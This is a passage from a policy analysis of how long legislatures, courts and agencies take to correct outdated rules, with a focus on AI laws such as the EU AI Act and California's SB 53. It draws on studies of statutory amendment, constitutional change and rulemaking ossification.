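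Analysts often underestimate how long a correction will take because they count only the corrections that happened. Suppose four provisions in comparable laws became outdated. The legislature fixed one after a year and another after three years, but the other two have each been out of date for eight years. The completed corrections took two years on average. But the four provisions were out of date for a total of 20 years, with two corrections, or one for every 10 years. Ten years is the better estimate, but four cases are too few to rely on, so a range would be better than a single figure.

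Tightening and loosening need separate estimates because an average of the two can be wrong for both. If a regime takes one year to loosen its rules and nine to tighten them, its average correction time is five years, but neither kind of correction takes five years. The difference may come from the text of the rules or from politics. Colorado's legislature narrowed its 2024 AI act within two years, under pressure from a lawsuit, but that is weak evidence of how long it would take to make an AI law stricter.

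### Who would notice, and who would object

The time needed to correct a rule includes the time it takes to notice that the rule doesn't fit. If researchers need a year to show that a threshold has failed and the legislature needs another year to change it, giving the job to an agency that could act in three months would cut the total only from two years to 15 months. In that case, better monitoring might save more time than a faster procedure.

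The people who notice a flaw in a rule may be unable to fix it. SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, so flaws in them should be noticed quickly. But the department can only recommend changes, which a legislator then has to take up. An analyst should check whether anyone both knows about the flaw and has the power to put a change on the agenda, and should lengthen the estimate if no one does.

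The last step is to ask who would lose money if lawmakers corrected the rule. Drift can give a rule defenders it did not have when it passed. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Cheer Up, Americans! Gridlock and Bureaucrats Actually Improve Our Politics* gives the example of the American tax break for "carried interest", which was meant to help small business people and real estate developers. As the private equity industry grew, the tax break came to serve some of the best-paid executives in the country, who now have good reason to defend it.

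Something similar could happen to a computing threshold. If companies learn to build dangerous models below it, they avoid the cost of publishing a safety framework and the risk of penalties, so they have a reason to oppose lowering it. Companies can also defend an outdated rule that burdens them. Large developers may be content with a pointless reporting duty if it costs their smaller rivals more.

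These groups have an advantage because a correction has to pass every veto point, and they need to block it at only one. In the Senate example, 34 votes can sustain a veto and 41 can keep a debate going. A friendly committee chair may make even those votes unnecessary. The analyst should check whether the groups that profit are few, well funded and close to someone who can block a bill. If they are, the analyst should move the estimate for that direction towards the slow end of the range. The estimate should probably move further the longer the rule has been out of date, since each year of profit gives the rule's defenders more money and a larger stake in keeping it.

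### From correction time to time spent out of date

An estimated correction time can be combined with a guess about how fast the rule will drift. Suppose a rule that fits goes out of date at a rate of λ a year, and lawmakers correct an outdated rule at a rate of μ a year. The average wait for either event is one divided by its rate, so a rate of 0.5 means two years. Over many cycles, the rule fits for 1/λ years at a time and is then out of date for 1/μ years. The long-run share of time that it spends out of date is therefore

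(1/μ) / (1/λ + 1/μ) = λ/(λ + μ).

Over a shorter period, it also matters whether the rule was right to begin with. Let p be the probability that the rule is out of date. It rises as fitting rules fail and falls as lawmakers correct outdated ones, so

dp/dt = λ(1 − p) − μp.

Solving this equation and averaging over the first T years gives

share of time out of date = p\* + (p₀ − p\*) × (1 − e^(−(λ+μ)T)) / ((λ+μ)T),

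where p\* is the long-run share, λ/(λ + μ), and p₀ is 0 for a rule that starts right and 1 for a rule that starts wrong.

This example uses a five-year period and a λ of 0.5, so a fitting rule lasts two years on average. It compares a rule that starts right but takes 20 years to correct (μ = 0.05) with a rule that starts wrong but takes two years to correct (μ = 0.5). For the first, the long-run share is 0.91 and the last fraction in the formula is 0.34, which gives 0.91 − 0.91 × 0.34, or about 60 per cent. For the second, the long-run share is 0.5 and the fraction is 0.20, which gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.20, also about 60 per cent. The table adds the other two combinations. All of these numbers are illustrative, not estimates for a real law.

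| Share of the first five years out of date | Takes 20 years to correct | Takes 2 years to correct |
|---|---|---|
| Starts right | 60% | 40% |
| Starts wrong | 94% | 60% |

In this example, being easy to correct is worth as much as being right at the start, but that depends on the period and the speed of drift. Over the first two years, the rule that starts right is clearly better, being out of date 36 per cent of the time against 72 per cent for the easily corrected rule. Over ten years it is worse, at 74 per cent against 55. If the technology moved more slowly, so that a fitting rule lasted ten years on average, the rule that starts right would be out of date for only 20 per cent of the first five years, against 43 per cent for the other. Ease of correction therefore deserves more weight when the field moves fast and the law is likely to stand for a long time.

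The model omits several things that could reverse a comparison:

- **The cost of each change.** Companies have to retrain staff and rewrite procedures whenever a rule changes. In the long run, lawmakers would change the quickly corrected rule about once every four years and the slowly corrected one about once every 22. With these rates, the slow regime would do better only if each change cost more than two years under an outdated rule.
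- **Changes for the worse.** If the legislature also spoiled good rules at a rate of 0.25 a year, the long-run share of time out of date under the fast regime would rise from 50 to 60 per cent.
- **Unequal harms.** The formula counts a year with a clumsy form the same as a year with a missing safeguard. It also ignores when the harm occurs, although a rule that starts wrong does its damage early, before anyone has had time to correct it.

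The constant rates are a simplification too. Entrenched interests can make a correction less likely over time, while a disaster can suddenly make it much more likely. A careful analyst would try several values of λ and μ and check whether the same rule is better each time.

### Scoring laws by their clauses

Since estimating correction times takes a lot of work, it is tempting to read the law and count the clauses that allow for change. Schrepel did a thorough version of this for eight EU digital laws adopted between 2022 and 2024, including the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. He scored each law on fourteen criteria in four groups:

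- monitoring, such as whether regulators have to collect data on the law's effects;
- triggers, such as whether the law sets a date for review or names indicators that call for one;
- adaptation, such as which parts the Commission can change without new legislation, and whether it can both tighten and loosen them;
- institutional learning, such as whether some body has the job of proposing changes.

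About 75 per cent of the eight EU laws required some data collection. Only two required machine-readable reports, and only the Digital Services Act required real-time monitoring, for very large platforms. Two laws, the AI Act and the Chips Act, named concrete performance indicators. Six made their reviews largely discretionary, with phrases such as "where appropriate". Reviews typically came every three to five years, and the Cyber Resilience Act's first review is not due until 2030. Under all eight laws, only the Commission could start a change.

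The AI Act did better than most, with annual reviews of its lists of prohibited and high-risk uses and a board of national representatives that can recommend amendments. But the Commission can ignore the board and cannot change the definition of an "AI system" without new legislation. Schrepel concludes that the EU has built "sensors without reflexes". He would let national authorities, technical bodies and civil society groups trigger a review once a problem passes a set threshold.

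The scoring helps with the fifth step of the procedure because it shows where information about a failing rule would stop. It doesn't measure how long corrections take, and these laws are so new that there is little to measure. The AI Act's history is another reason to treat the scores with some caution. A single body, the Commission, is in charge of proposals, but this evidently didn't obstruct the 2026 postponement of some duties, which the Commission itself had proposed. The same arrangement could be a serious problem for someone who wanted the Act tightened against the Commission's wishes.

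### Whether amendment rules predict amendments

Political scientists have tested how well amendment clauses predict how often a document changes, using a much larger set of documents, the world's constitutions. Most constitutions contain exact rules for amending them, so a researcher can rank them by how hard they are to amend and see whether the harder ones change less often.

Tom Ginsburg and James Melton's *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014) argues that a country's "amendment culture" predicts constitutional change better than its amendment rule does. Amendment culture means shared attitudes about whether amendment is desirable, whatever the issue. Nobody had measured these attitudes across countries, so Ginsburg and Melton used the rate at which each country had amended its previous constitution as a proxy.

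In *Cultural Theories of Constitutional Amendments*, Tsebelis describes how Ginsburg and Melton compared amendment rates with the size of the majority required, the number of bodies that had to approve an amendment, the need for votes in more than one session, and several other features. Most of these features had no statistically significant effect, and constitutions that required larger majorities even tended to change more often. Only the amendment rate of the previous constitution was a significant predictor.

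When Ginsburg and Melton compared existing indexes of how hard constitutions are to amend, only three pairs had a correlation above 0.5. Experts who read the same amendment clauses disagreed about which were hard to satisfy, so an index of AI laws built the same way may also be unreliable.

A constitution's formal amendment rules can mislead about how hard it is to change. In *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability* (2016), Contiades and Fotiadou point out that Britain has no special procedure for changing its constitution, yet politicians' self-restraint makes change difficult. Greece requires a general election between two parliamentary votes on an amendment, which was supposed to give the people a say. But Greek voters normally choose a party for other reasons, and the main obstacle is distrust between the parties rather than the election.

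Tsebelis thinks Ginsburg and Melton were wrong to dismiss amendment rules, and two of his objections are strong. First, when democracies replaced their constitutions, most of them kept the same amendment procedure. A country's old amendment rate may therefore predict its new one because the rules stayed the same, whatever its culture. But this evidence comes from a narrower group of countries than Ginsburg and Melton studied. Second, including the past amendment rate in a statistical analysis can hide the effect of everything else. Tsebelis ran a simulation in which the rules mattered by design, and the analysis still failed to detect most of their effects.

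The measure of culture also gives some odd results. Albert notes in *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* that the United States gets the lowest possible score because nobody ever amended the Articles of Confederation, its constitution in the 1780s. Americans have amended the present Constitution 27 times. Culture may still matter. Tarabar and Young's *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?* used surveys of national attitudes in 54 countries and found that more individualistic countries, and those less averse to uncertainty, amended their constitutions more often.

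Tsebelis then ran his own test on 103 democracies. He built an index of how hard each constitution is to amend, combining the number of bodies that must approve an amendment and the majorities they need, and he asked experts to rate how important each amendment was. The average democracy had amended its constitution in about one year out of four. He estimates that a constitution near the easy end of his index is amended in about 37 per cent of years, compared with about 7 per cent for one near the hard end.

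His main finding is that strict rules make amendments rare, but permissive rules only make them possible. Countries with permissive rules differ widely in how often they pass amendments. This pattern was clear for important amendments but not statistically significant when he counted all amendments.

Constitutions differ from AI statutes, and a high rate of amendment does not prove that countries are correcting their mistakes. But the dispute suggests that a long list of veto points, with people at each point who disagree, is good evidence that an important correction will be slow. A short list is much weaker evidence that it will be fast, so the analyst also needs to know how often the legislature or agency has used its freedom to repair a rule.

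## Rules fixed in statute and rules left to the courts

Congress amends federal statutes constantly. In *The Amended Statute*, Cross (2025) searched the official record of federal laws and found nearly half a million amendments since the Founding. Congress made none through the 1830s and now makes more than 8,000 a year. It passes so few bills a year that most amendments evidently pass in large batches, and Cross found single statutes that made thousands. A small fix to an AI law could pass the same way, as long as nobody able to remove it from the larger bill objected.

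### How often Congress revises important laws

Cross's total includes every change, however trivial, so it is a poor measure of how often Congress repairs an important provision. Major repeals are easier to isolate. Using newspapers and reference works, Ragusa and Birkhead listed 89 of them between 1877 and 2012 for *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, or about two every three years. They then used survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to study how long patients live, to find out what leads to a law being repealed sooner.

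In a summary of the research, Ragusa and Birkhead (2015) explain that party strength had the largest effect on repeals. Repeals are most likely when a united party takes control after a long time in the minority. When Republicans won both chambers for 1995, a standard increase in their unity raised the estimated probability of repeal by 208 per cent. Greater unity made no difference for a party that had controlled both chambers throughout the previous decade. The timing of repeals generally seems to depend more on elections than on evidence that a law has failed, although Congress often repealed wartime laws soon after the war ended, when their purpose had plainly gone.

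Amendments short of repeal follow a somewhat different pattern. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, found that Congress amends a significant law sooner if it passed under divided government or when the House and Senate were far apart. A federal AI statute passed in 2027 or 2028 would meet the first condition. On this evidence, Congress would be more likely than usual to amend it early, whatever durability the sponsors of the June draft hoped for.

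The pattern may reverse as a law ages. *Can impact assessments tame legislative drift?* (Brenner and Fazekas, 2021) reviews the American research and cites Ragusa's 2010 finding that laws passed under one-party control are more likely to change over the long run. It also cites Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), who followed federal domestic programmes and found that a shift in the governing party's ideology put a programme at more risk than a change in the size of the party's majority. Several of these studies found that the risk was highest in the first ten years.

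Brenner and Fazekas studied all the primary legislation that France, Hungary, Italy and the United Kingdom enacted between 2006 and 2012. Of the 2,660 laws, 591 were amended at least once before the end of 2012. The monthly chance of a first amendment was highest in the first 20 to 30 months and then fell steeply. The risk of a first amendment was more than twice as high for British laws as for the others. Longer laws also had a higher rate of first amendment, by about 0.8 per cent for each extra thousand words, or about 38 per cent for an extra 40,000 words.

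The fall after 30 months may have happened because the laws still unchanged by then were the good ones, or because some of them had calcified, meaning that they stayed unchanged although people widely saw them as outdated. The data cannot separate these explanations, because none of these studies recorded whether a law had stopped fitting its purpose.

Laws that had gone through a formal impact assessment, a study of likely costs and benefits before enactment, were first amended at a rate 32 to 42 per cent lower than other laws. Brenner and Fazekas regard this as a benefit, since frequent early changes create uncertainty. But they also suggest that governments use assessments to constrain their successors. A low rate of amendment could therefore mean that the drafters made fewer mistakes, or that their mistakes became harder to fix.

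### Three statutes that went wrong

Individual cases show more clearly who kept a failing provision in place. The three below are well known because they failed, so they can't be used to estimate how common failure is.

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict dangerous industrial chemicals, but required it to choose the "least burdensome" way to provide adequate protection. In 1989, after ten years of work, the agency banned most uses of asbestos. A federal appeals court threw out most of the ban in 1991 because the EPA had not shown that every milder option would be inadequate. After failing to ban asbestos, the agency had little prospect of banning anything else under the act, and it issued no further bans of existing chemicals under that section for the next 25 years.

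Senator Frank Lautenberg, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced bills to fix the act from 2005 onwards, but none passed. The chemical industry then changed its mind and came to prefer a stronger national law to a growing number of state ones, because states had begun to restrict chemicals and the EU had adopted much stricter rules. Lautenberg agreed on a bill with a Republican, David Vitter, in May 2013 and died the next month. Negotiators spent three more years on the details, above all on how far the new law would override state laws. The House passed the bill by 403 votes to 12, and President Obama signed it in June 2016. The new law removed the "least burdensome" requirement.

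This failure resulted from a legal test that required the agency to prove too much, and it had little to do with technology. Congress knew about the defect by 1991.

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 is a purer case of drift. Under the act, police need a warrant to read an email that has been on a provider's server for 180 days or less. For an older email they can use a subpoena, which no judge has to approve. The distinction made some sense in 1986, when storage was expensive and people downloaded their messages, so an email left on a server for six months looked abandoned. It stopped making sense once people began keeping years of email in free webmail accounts.

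A federal appeals court held in 2010 that the Constitution requires a warrant for email of any age. The ruling bound only four states, but the large providers began to demand warrants everywhere, which made amending the statute much less urgent. In April 2016 the House voted 419 to 0 to require a warrant in all cases, and it passed the bill again in 2017. The Senate did not pass it either time. Civil regulators such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, which can issue subpoenas but cannot obtain warrants, had objected to the bill, and some senators wanted to add new powers for the FBI.

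Congress amended the act more easily when investigators wanted the change. It widened their access to communications records within seven weeks of the attacks of September 2001. In July 2016 another court ruled that a warrant under the act did not reach emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. Congress reversed that result 20 months later in a section of a large spending bill, with support from both the Justice Department and Microsoft. Amending the act to limit investigators' access was nearly impossible, even when the House supported it unanimously.

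The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 settled a dispute between record companies and the makers of digital tape recorders. The manufacturers agreed to pay a royalty on each machine and to build in a system that blocked copies of copies. In return, consumers could record music at home without being sued. The act's definitions covered machines made mainly for copying music and left out general-purpose computers.

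In 1998 Diamond Multimedia began selling the Rio, a portable MP3 player. The record industry sued, and in June 1999 an appeals court held that the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 did not cover the Rio, because the player copied music from a computer's hard drive. From then on the act applied to very little that people bought. The drafters had allowed for technical change by letting the Secretary of Commerce approve other copy-control systems without going back to Congress. But the Secretary could not change the definition of a recording device, which was the part that failed.

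Congress never corrected the definition, and it is unclear who would have lobbied for a change. Electronics companies were happy to be outside the act, while record companies turned to suing file-sharing services and later to licensing. In 2020 a court was still applying the 1992 wording to car music systems.

### An amendment in eight months

The EU's amendment of its AI Act went much faster. The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to several digital laws, on 19 November 2025. The part on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, had been due to start six days later. The amendment moved them to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028.

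The problem began before the proposal. Companies were supposed to show compliance by following technical standards, but the European standards bodies had missed their original deadline of April 2025. Measured from that date, the correction took about 15 months, which is still quick.

The August deadline was probably the main reason the change happened so quickly. When a legislature does nothing, the current situation normally stays in place, but here doing nothing would have brought expensive duties into force without the standards that explained them. The deadline gave supporters of a delay a date to organize around, and it meant opponents could not win just by stalling. The change was also simple, since legislators can agree on a new date without agreeing on what the duties should be.

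Politics helped too. European elections in 2024 had moved the Parliament to the right, and the Trump administration was pressing for looser rules. Borghetto and Mäder (2014), in *EU law revisions and legislative drift*, studied whether major revisions of EU laws follow changes in what decision-makers want. They call such changes "legislative drift", which is different from a rule losing its fit. According to Brenner and Fazekas, Borghetto and Mäder found that ideological change made revision more likely. The AI Act's amendment fits that finding, although the missing standards were a problem regardless of ideology.

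The Commission also saved time on preparation. A week before it proposed the Digital Omnibus, Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for constitutional lawyers, pointed out that none of that year's earlier omnibus proposals had gone through a proper impact assessment or full public consultation. The Commission had justified this for the first proposal by arguing that the matter was urgent and that the original laws had already been assessed. The Digital Omnibus also came with a shorter staff paper instead of a full assessment. If Brenner and Fazekas are right that unassessed laws change sooner, the EU may have to revise this one soon.

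The change mostly delayed the high-risk duties rather than improving them. A company that screens job applicants with software will face much the same obligations in December 2027 as it would have faced in August 2026. The delay was reasonable if the standards arrive in the meantime. But the duties had never applied, so nobody could have learned from experience which were too strict or too weak, and the amendment contains little about how fast the EU would act on such evidence.

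The legislators made one substantive addition, a ban on AI apps that produce fake nude images of real people, which took effect in December 2026. So the same procedure can tighten rules as well as loosen them. But the ban had an unusually sympathetic cause and few open opponents, so a proposal to put new burdens on the largest AI developers would be a harder test of whether the procedure can tighten rules.

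### Duties that switch on when a condition is met

Legislatures can reduce the need for amendments by writing future changes into the law at the start. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany proposes that they pass sets of rules now, with later events determining which rules apply. The simplest form is a trigger, which might require developers to stop training models on material about human psychological weaknesses once the models reach a stated benchmark. A sliding scale would work more gradually, for example by allowing fewer people to use a model for biological research as it became more capable. Skladany also borrows the decision tree from machine learning, so that a law might raise unemployment benefits if AI destroyed jobs or improve sick leave if it created them.

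Skladany expects three benefits. Lawmakers could act before a problem grew too large to control, they would have to think through several possible futures, and companies would know in advance how the rules would change. This advance notice partly answers the objection that easy revision makes law unpredictable. Several AI companies have already made voluntary commitments in the same form, promising particular safeguards once a model has a particular ability. Skladany notes that these promises carry no penalties and do not bind other companies.

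Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, recommend a related device, the sunrise clause, which delays a duty until a stated condition holds. Their condition usually concerns what the government is able to do. They argue that requiring a developer's safety documents produces only the appearance of oversight if nobody at the agency can evaluate them. The Commission's first draft of the Digital Omnibus similarly tied the start of the high-risk duties to a finding that the standards were ready, with a final date in case they never were. The adopted amendment instead sets fixed dates, which are easier to plan for but could turn out wrong again.

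A condition works well when an independent body measures it and nobody can easily manipulate the result. American Social Security benefits have risen with consumer prices since 1975 without a yearly vote. AI has few measures of that quality. A benchmark can go out of date as easily as a computing threshold, and a developer that wants to avoid a duty might train a model to score just below the trigger. Job losses are measured more reliably, but economists would disagree about how many AI had caused, and someone would have to settle the question before the law could respond.

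Legislators can also override what a statute automatically requires. In 1997 Congress adopted a formula that cut the fees Medicare paid to doctors whenever spending grew too fast. Doctors protested after the formula cut fees in 2002, and from 2003 Congress overrode further cuts 17 times before repealing the formula in 2015. Legislators might likewise override or repeal an automatic duty that hurt a well-organised industry.

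The more serious weakness of conditional statutes is that drafters can write triggers only for problems they foresee. According to an essay in The Regulatory Review, officials in the early days of steam trains worried that passengers would run out of oxygen at more than 20 miles an hour, and neglected the far greater danger of exploding boilers. A conditional statute written then would have included a trigger for train speed but none for boiler explosions.

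Suppose a conditional law takes six months to automatically correct the problems its drafters foresaw, while the legislature takes ten years to correct the others. If the drafters foresaw half of the problems, the average correction time is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 10, or 5.25 years. Cutting the automatic correction time from six months to one day would lower the average only to about five years. Conditional duties are therefore a useful addition to ordinary amendment but a poor substitute for it.

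### Leaving the rules to judges

The other way to need fewer amendments is to pass fewer statutes. Dickinson and Frazier argue that legislators should rely mainly on the common law and its general duties, such as the duty to take reasonable care. They think technology-specific statutes are "sticky", because the businesses that adapt to them come to defend them. A large state can also spread its mistakes. California's flammability rule for furniture became a national standard in practice, and only later did people understand the health costs of the flame-retardant chemicals that manufacturers used to meet it. (That rule came from a state agency, so statutes are evidently not the only law that sticks.)

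If legislators insist on acting, Dickinson and Frazier want them to include expiry dates, sunrise clauses and mandatory reviews. They doubt legislators will do this, because voters reward visible action more than patient revision.

Their alternative is roughly to have courts apply existing liability law to AI. If a chatbot falsely states that a named person committed a crime, a court can ask whether the company was at fault in publishing a damaging falsehood, because defamation law has never required a human to have composed the words. If an autonomous machine injures someone, a court can ask whether the design was defective, whether the warnings were adequate and whether the operator was careless. If the machine is too complex for the victim to prove what went wrong, existing doctrines sometimes let a jury infer negligence from the accident itself. None of this requires defining AI, so there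 is no definition to go out of date. Lawsuits also bring out facts about failures that no legislator could have anticipated.

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) traces a cycle of wonder, fear and legislation from the printing press through the elevator to ChatGPT, and argues that legislators and regulators cannot gather the detailed, changing knowledge they would need to write good rules for such technologies. Dickinson also expects the largest companies to shape the rules and officials to enforce them with their own careers in mind. Staff at the Food and Drug Administration, for instance, take the blame when they approve a harmful drug but rarely when they delay a good one, which gives them a reason to be too cautious. Dickinson concludes that legal change in response to new technology should be "rare, modest, and general".

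His main case study is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Congress passed it in 1986 to deal with hackers who broke into sensitive systems, and in 1996 extended it to essentially any computer connected to the internet. Because the act also punished anyone who exceeded "authorized access", prosecutors and companies began to use it against people who broke an employer's computer policy. The act is a good example of a statute that outgrew its purpose, but it is weaker evidence for relying on the courts, since the Supreme Court did not settle on a narrower reading until 2021, 25 years after Congress widened the act.

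#### How well courts correct themselves

Dickinson and Frazier concede that courts can be slow but argue that slowness "can be a virtue when the alternative is locking in mistakes". That is true if the existing common-law rule is sound, but slow courts also keep a mistaken rule in place, just as a slow legislature would.

Under a nineteenth-century rule, a person injured by a defective product could generally sue only the seller they had dealt with, which protected manufacturers who sold through dealers. New York's highest court abandoned the rule in 1916, in a case about a car with a defective wheel. Massachusetts kept it until 1946. Each state has its own common law, so a correction in one state gives judges elsewhere a reason to follow but does not bind them.

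Courts seldom overrule themselves. *The Hazards of Precedent* examines about 50,000 opinions that the Illinois Supreme Court issued between 1819 and 2005. Later decisions overruled 413 of them, and the long-run chance of being overruled was about 1 per cent. The figure makes precedent look more rigid than it is, because most of those opinions presumably deserved to survive, and because judges can change the law less openly by "distinguishing" an old case, which means finding a difference in the facts that justifies a different result.

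*The Evolution of Common Law* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2006) models that process formally. Judges have political biases and can distinguish precedents, though doing so takes effort. Each biased judge distorts the law, but judges with different views add distinctions that make it more precise, and over time their biases tend to cancel out. The law therefore improves on average even if no judge is trying to improve it. This is the best theoretical support for the common-law approach, though the result is about averages over many decisions.

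The number of cases courts decide seriously limits how well they can develop rules for AI. Courts may see hundreds of cases about chatbots that defame people or give bad medical advice, and their rules on those subjects could become quite good. They will see few cases about a frontier model that helps someone kill thousands of people, and even one such disaster would be unacceptable. Private settlements further reduce the number of precedents. Judges also cannot revisit a rule that seems to be failing until someone with a suitable injury, enough money and a willingness to appeal brings a case.

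Liability has some effect before anyone is hurt, because a company that expects to pay for accidents will try to prevent them. But no company can pay more than it owns, so the threat of liability is weaker for the disasters that the state frontier laws address. Dickinson and Frazier would still allow "targeted, temporary statutes" where new systemic risks emerge, and narrow federal law where conduct crosses state lines. They and supporters of the frontier laws therefore disagree partly about whether such risks have emerged. The case for letting courts develop the rules first is much stronger for ordinary injuries.

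### What to look for in a bill

The parts of a bill most likely to need correction are usually easy to spot on a first reading, especially the numbers. The 180-day rule in the 1986 privacy act depended on the price of storage, and the computing thresholds in current AI laws depend on how efficiently developers can train models.

Definitions deserve more attention than they get, because they determine whether the rest of the law applies. Drafters can test the wording by describing a product that would raise the same concern without meeting the definition, as the Rio did in 1998. For an AI bill, that might be a dangerous system built from several small models, none of which would count as a frontier model.

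A third warning sign is a bill that requires a particular technical method, such as one kind of watermark on AI-generated images or one test before release. If someone finds a way to remove the watermark, companies will still have to apply it, and they may have little reason to develop a better one. A bill that specifies a result, such as images that a set share of detection tools can identify, leaves more room for improvement, although that share is another number that may need changing.

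The chemicals act suggests also checking how much an official must prove before acting. Its "least burdensome" requirement contains no number and mentions no technology, yet it disabled the law for a quarter of a century. If a bill lets someone adjust its terms, the reader should check which ones. The recording act let an official replace the copy-control system, but that was not the part that failed.

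## Rules delegated to agencies

If Congress has allowed an agency to adjust a definition or a computing threshold, the agency can correct it without a vote in either chamber. That avoids most of the veto points that kept the 180-day email rule in place. But the agency has to follow a procedure of its own, and the White House, the courts and Congress can each stop or undo the change.

### How a federal agency changes a rule

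A federal agency normally revises a rule by the same steps it took to write it. Suppose an agency wanted to lower the threshold in a frontier AI rule from 10^26 computing operations to 10^25. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, describe most of the steps and their time limits:

1. The agency gathers evidence and drafts a proposal. No general time limit applies.
2. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which is part of the White House, reviews the draft if it is significant. It has up to 90 days.
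3. The agency publishes the proposal and takes public comments, usually for 30 to 60 days but sometimes for 180.
4. The agency answers the material comments and writes the final rule, again with no general time limit.
5. The White House office reviews the final version for up to another 90 days.
6. The agency publishes the final rule, which normally takes effect at least 30 days later, or 60 days later if its economic effects are large.
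7. Opponents can ask a court to strike the rule down.

The stages with time limits can take about ten months if the White House uses all of its time, and the stages without limits can take much longer. *Dynamic Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2017) cites an earlier study of rules limiting toxic air pollutants, which found that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took an average of four years just to propose each one. During that time the agency logged more than a hundred contacts per rule with regulated companies.

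An AI rule that required companies to report information would also need clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which applies when an agency asks the same questions of ten or more people or companies. Mark and Scher list steps for this clearance that add up to 268 days, although their stated total of 208 omits one step. The agency can do some of this work during the rulemaking, but if it changed its reporting form whenever models changed, it might have to seek clearance each time.

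Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Policymaking Mechanisms for Regulatory Dynamism*, put the average for the whole rulemaking process at four years. The figure comes from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. It is based on case studies of 16 rules, which took from about one year to nearly 14. All 16 came from a set of major rules, so the average is a reasonable warning of how long an important AI rule could take, but a poor estimate for the thousands of routine ones.

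The law lets agencies skip public comment when they have "good cause", for example in an emergency or when a change is too minor to interest the public. An agency can also issue a "direct final rule", which takes effect after a few months unless somebody objects. Lowering an AI threshold would probably not qualify as minor, since it would change which companies the rule covers. An agency that claimed an emergency would risk a lawsuit.

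In court, the agency has to show that it considered the relevant evidence and gave a reasonable explanation, whether it is loosening a rule or tightening it. In the leading case, from 1983, the Supreme Court ruled against the Reagan administration's attempt to drop a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts because the government had not adequately explained the change.

### The ossification debate

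Many legal scholars think these procedures have become so burdensome that agencies avoid using them. *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (McGarity, 1992) made the best-known case for this view, known as the ossification thesis. Under the simple procedure Congress created in 1946, an agency published a proposal, read the comments and briefly explained its decision. From the 1970s, judges examined agencies' reasoning in detail, presidents demanded economic analyses, and Congress added requirements such as studies of the effect on small businesses.

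McGarity (2013) argued to a Senate subcommittee, in *Testimony of Thomas O. McGarity*, that an agency that has gone through the difficult process of writing a rule has "every incentive to leave well enough alone". The EPA, for instance, must re-examine its main air quality standards every five years but has rarely finished on time unless somebody sued. McGarity added that agencies experiment less when they expect a change to be costly and hard to undo. This would make an agency reluctant to try a provisional AI threshold, even when it is uncertain and ought to prefer one.

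Agencies may also turn to informal guidance, which is quicker to issue but gives the public no chance to comment. ACUS, the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, reported in 1993 that many agencies had done this. Companies may find such guidance too impermanent to plan around.

#### What the Interior Department's record shows

Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, collected every proposal that the Department of the Interior issued under the standard procedure between 1950 and 1990. The department issued 2,792 proposals and 2,718 final rules, on subjects from national parks to endangered species. If the ossification thesis were right, it should have issued fewer rules and taken longer to complete them after about 1975.

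The department became slower at completing rules but issued over 50 per cent more of them a year in the later period than in the earlier one. The share of proposals it completed barely changed, from nearly 89 per cent to nearly 88. The table shows how long the completed rules took after the proposal was published.

| Share of rules completed | Proposed 1950–1975 | Proposed 1976–1990 |
|---|---|---|
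| Within 200 days | about 80% | about 40% |
| Within one year | about 90% | about 65% |
| Within two years | over 90% | about 90% |

Only 17 of the rules took five years or more. Yackee and Yackee conclude that the evidence for a serious or widespread problem is fairly weak. They also suggest that some of the delay led to better explanations. In the early period, the National Park Service's final rules averaged 849 words, and the agency sometimes dismissed the comments in a single sentence. In the later period, its final rules averaged 4,014 words.

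In *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, Yackee and Yackee (2010) studied all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and found that agencies could still issue many rules fairly quickly. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) describes a study of 150 EPA rules that found barely any link between White House review and how long a rule took.

Pierce (2012) replied in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* that nothing in the Interior Department study undermines the thesis. That seems too strong, since the department's output rose when the thesis suggests it should have fallen. But the study has two important limits, both of which Yackee and Yackee acknowledge. It measures time only from when the department publishes a proposal, so it misses the drafting stage, which took the EPA four years for its air pollution rules. It also cannot detect proposals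 that officials never made because they expected a fight.

The study also counts every rule equally. McGarity concedes that the process works well enough for minor rules, and even for many that officially count as major. He limits his claim to "high stakes" rules, which companies will spend heavily to stop. The Interior Department's data give this narrower claim some support. After 1975 the department completed almost all its ordinary wildlife rules within a year, but fewer than 60 per cent of its more contentious endangered species rules. Similarly, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) proposed a limit on silica dust in August 2013, predicting it would save nearly 700 lives a year, but did not issue the final rule until March 2016.

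#### How often agencies revise their rules

Wagner and colleagues tested one part of the thesis, the claim that agencies leave old rules alone, by tracing 183 rules in four programmes at the EPA, OSHA and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The agencies had revised 73 per cent of the rules at least once and issued 462 revisions in all. The EPA had revised all 21 of its rules on chemical testing, while OSHA and the FCC had revised a little over half of theirs.

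Many of these revisions were tiny. In one, OSHA changed "of" to "or" in a table. But a small edit can matter a lot. When OSHA changed "should" to "shall" in a rule on concrete construction, it apparently turned advice into a legal duty. Over the years OSHA published 361 pages of revisions to a single rule.

Agencies took comments through the full procedure for only a third of the revisions. For another quarter, they consulted people in some other way, such as by inviting objections after publication. More than 99 per cent of the revisions arose from the agencies' ordinary work, although presidents since Jimmy Carter have repeatedly ordered formal reviews of old rules. OSHA also did not revise its rules noticeably more often after a change of president. This suggests that agencies revise rules mainly when somebody brings them a problem.

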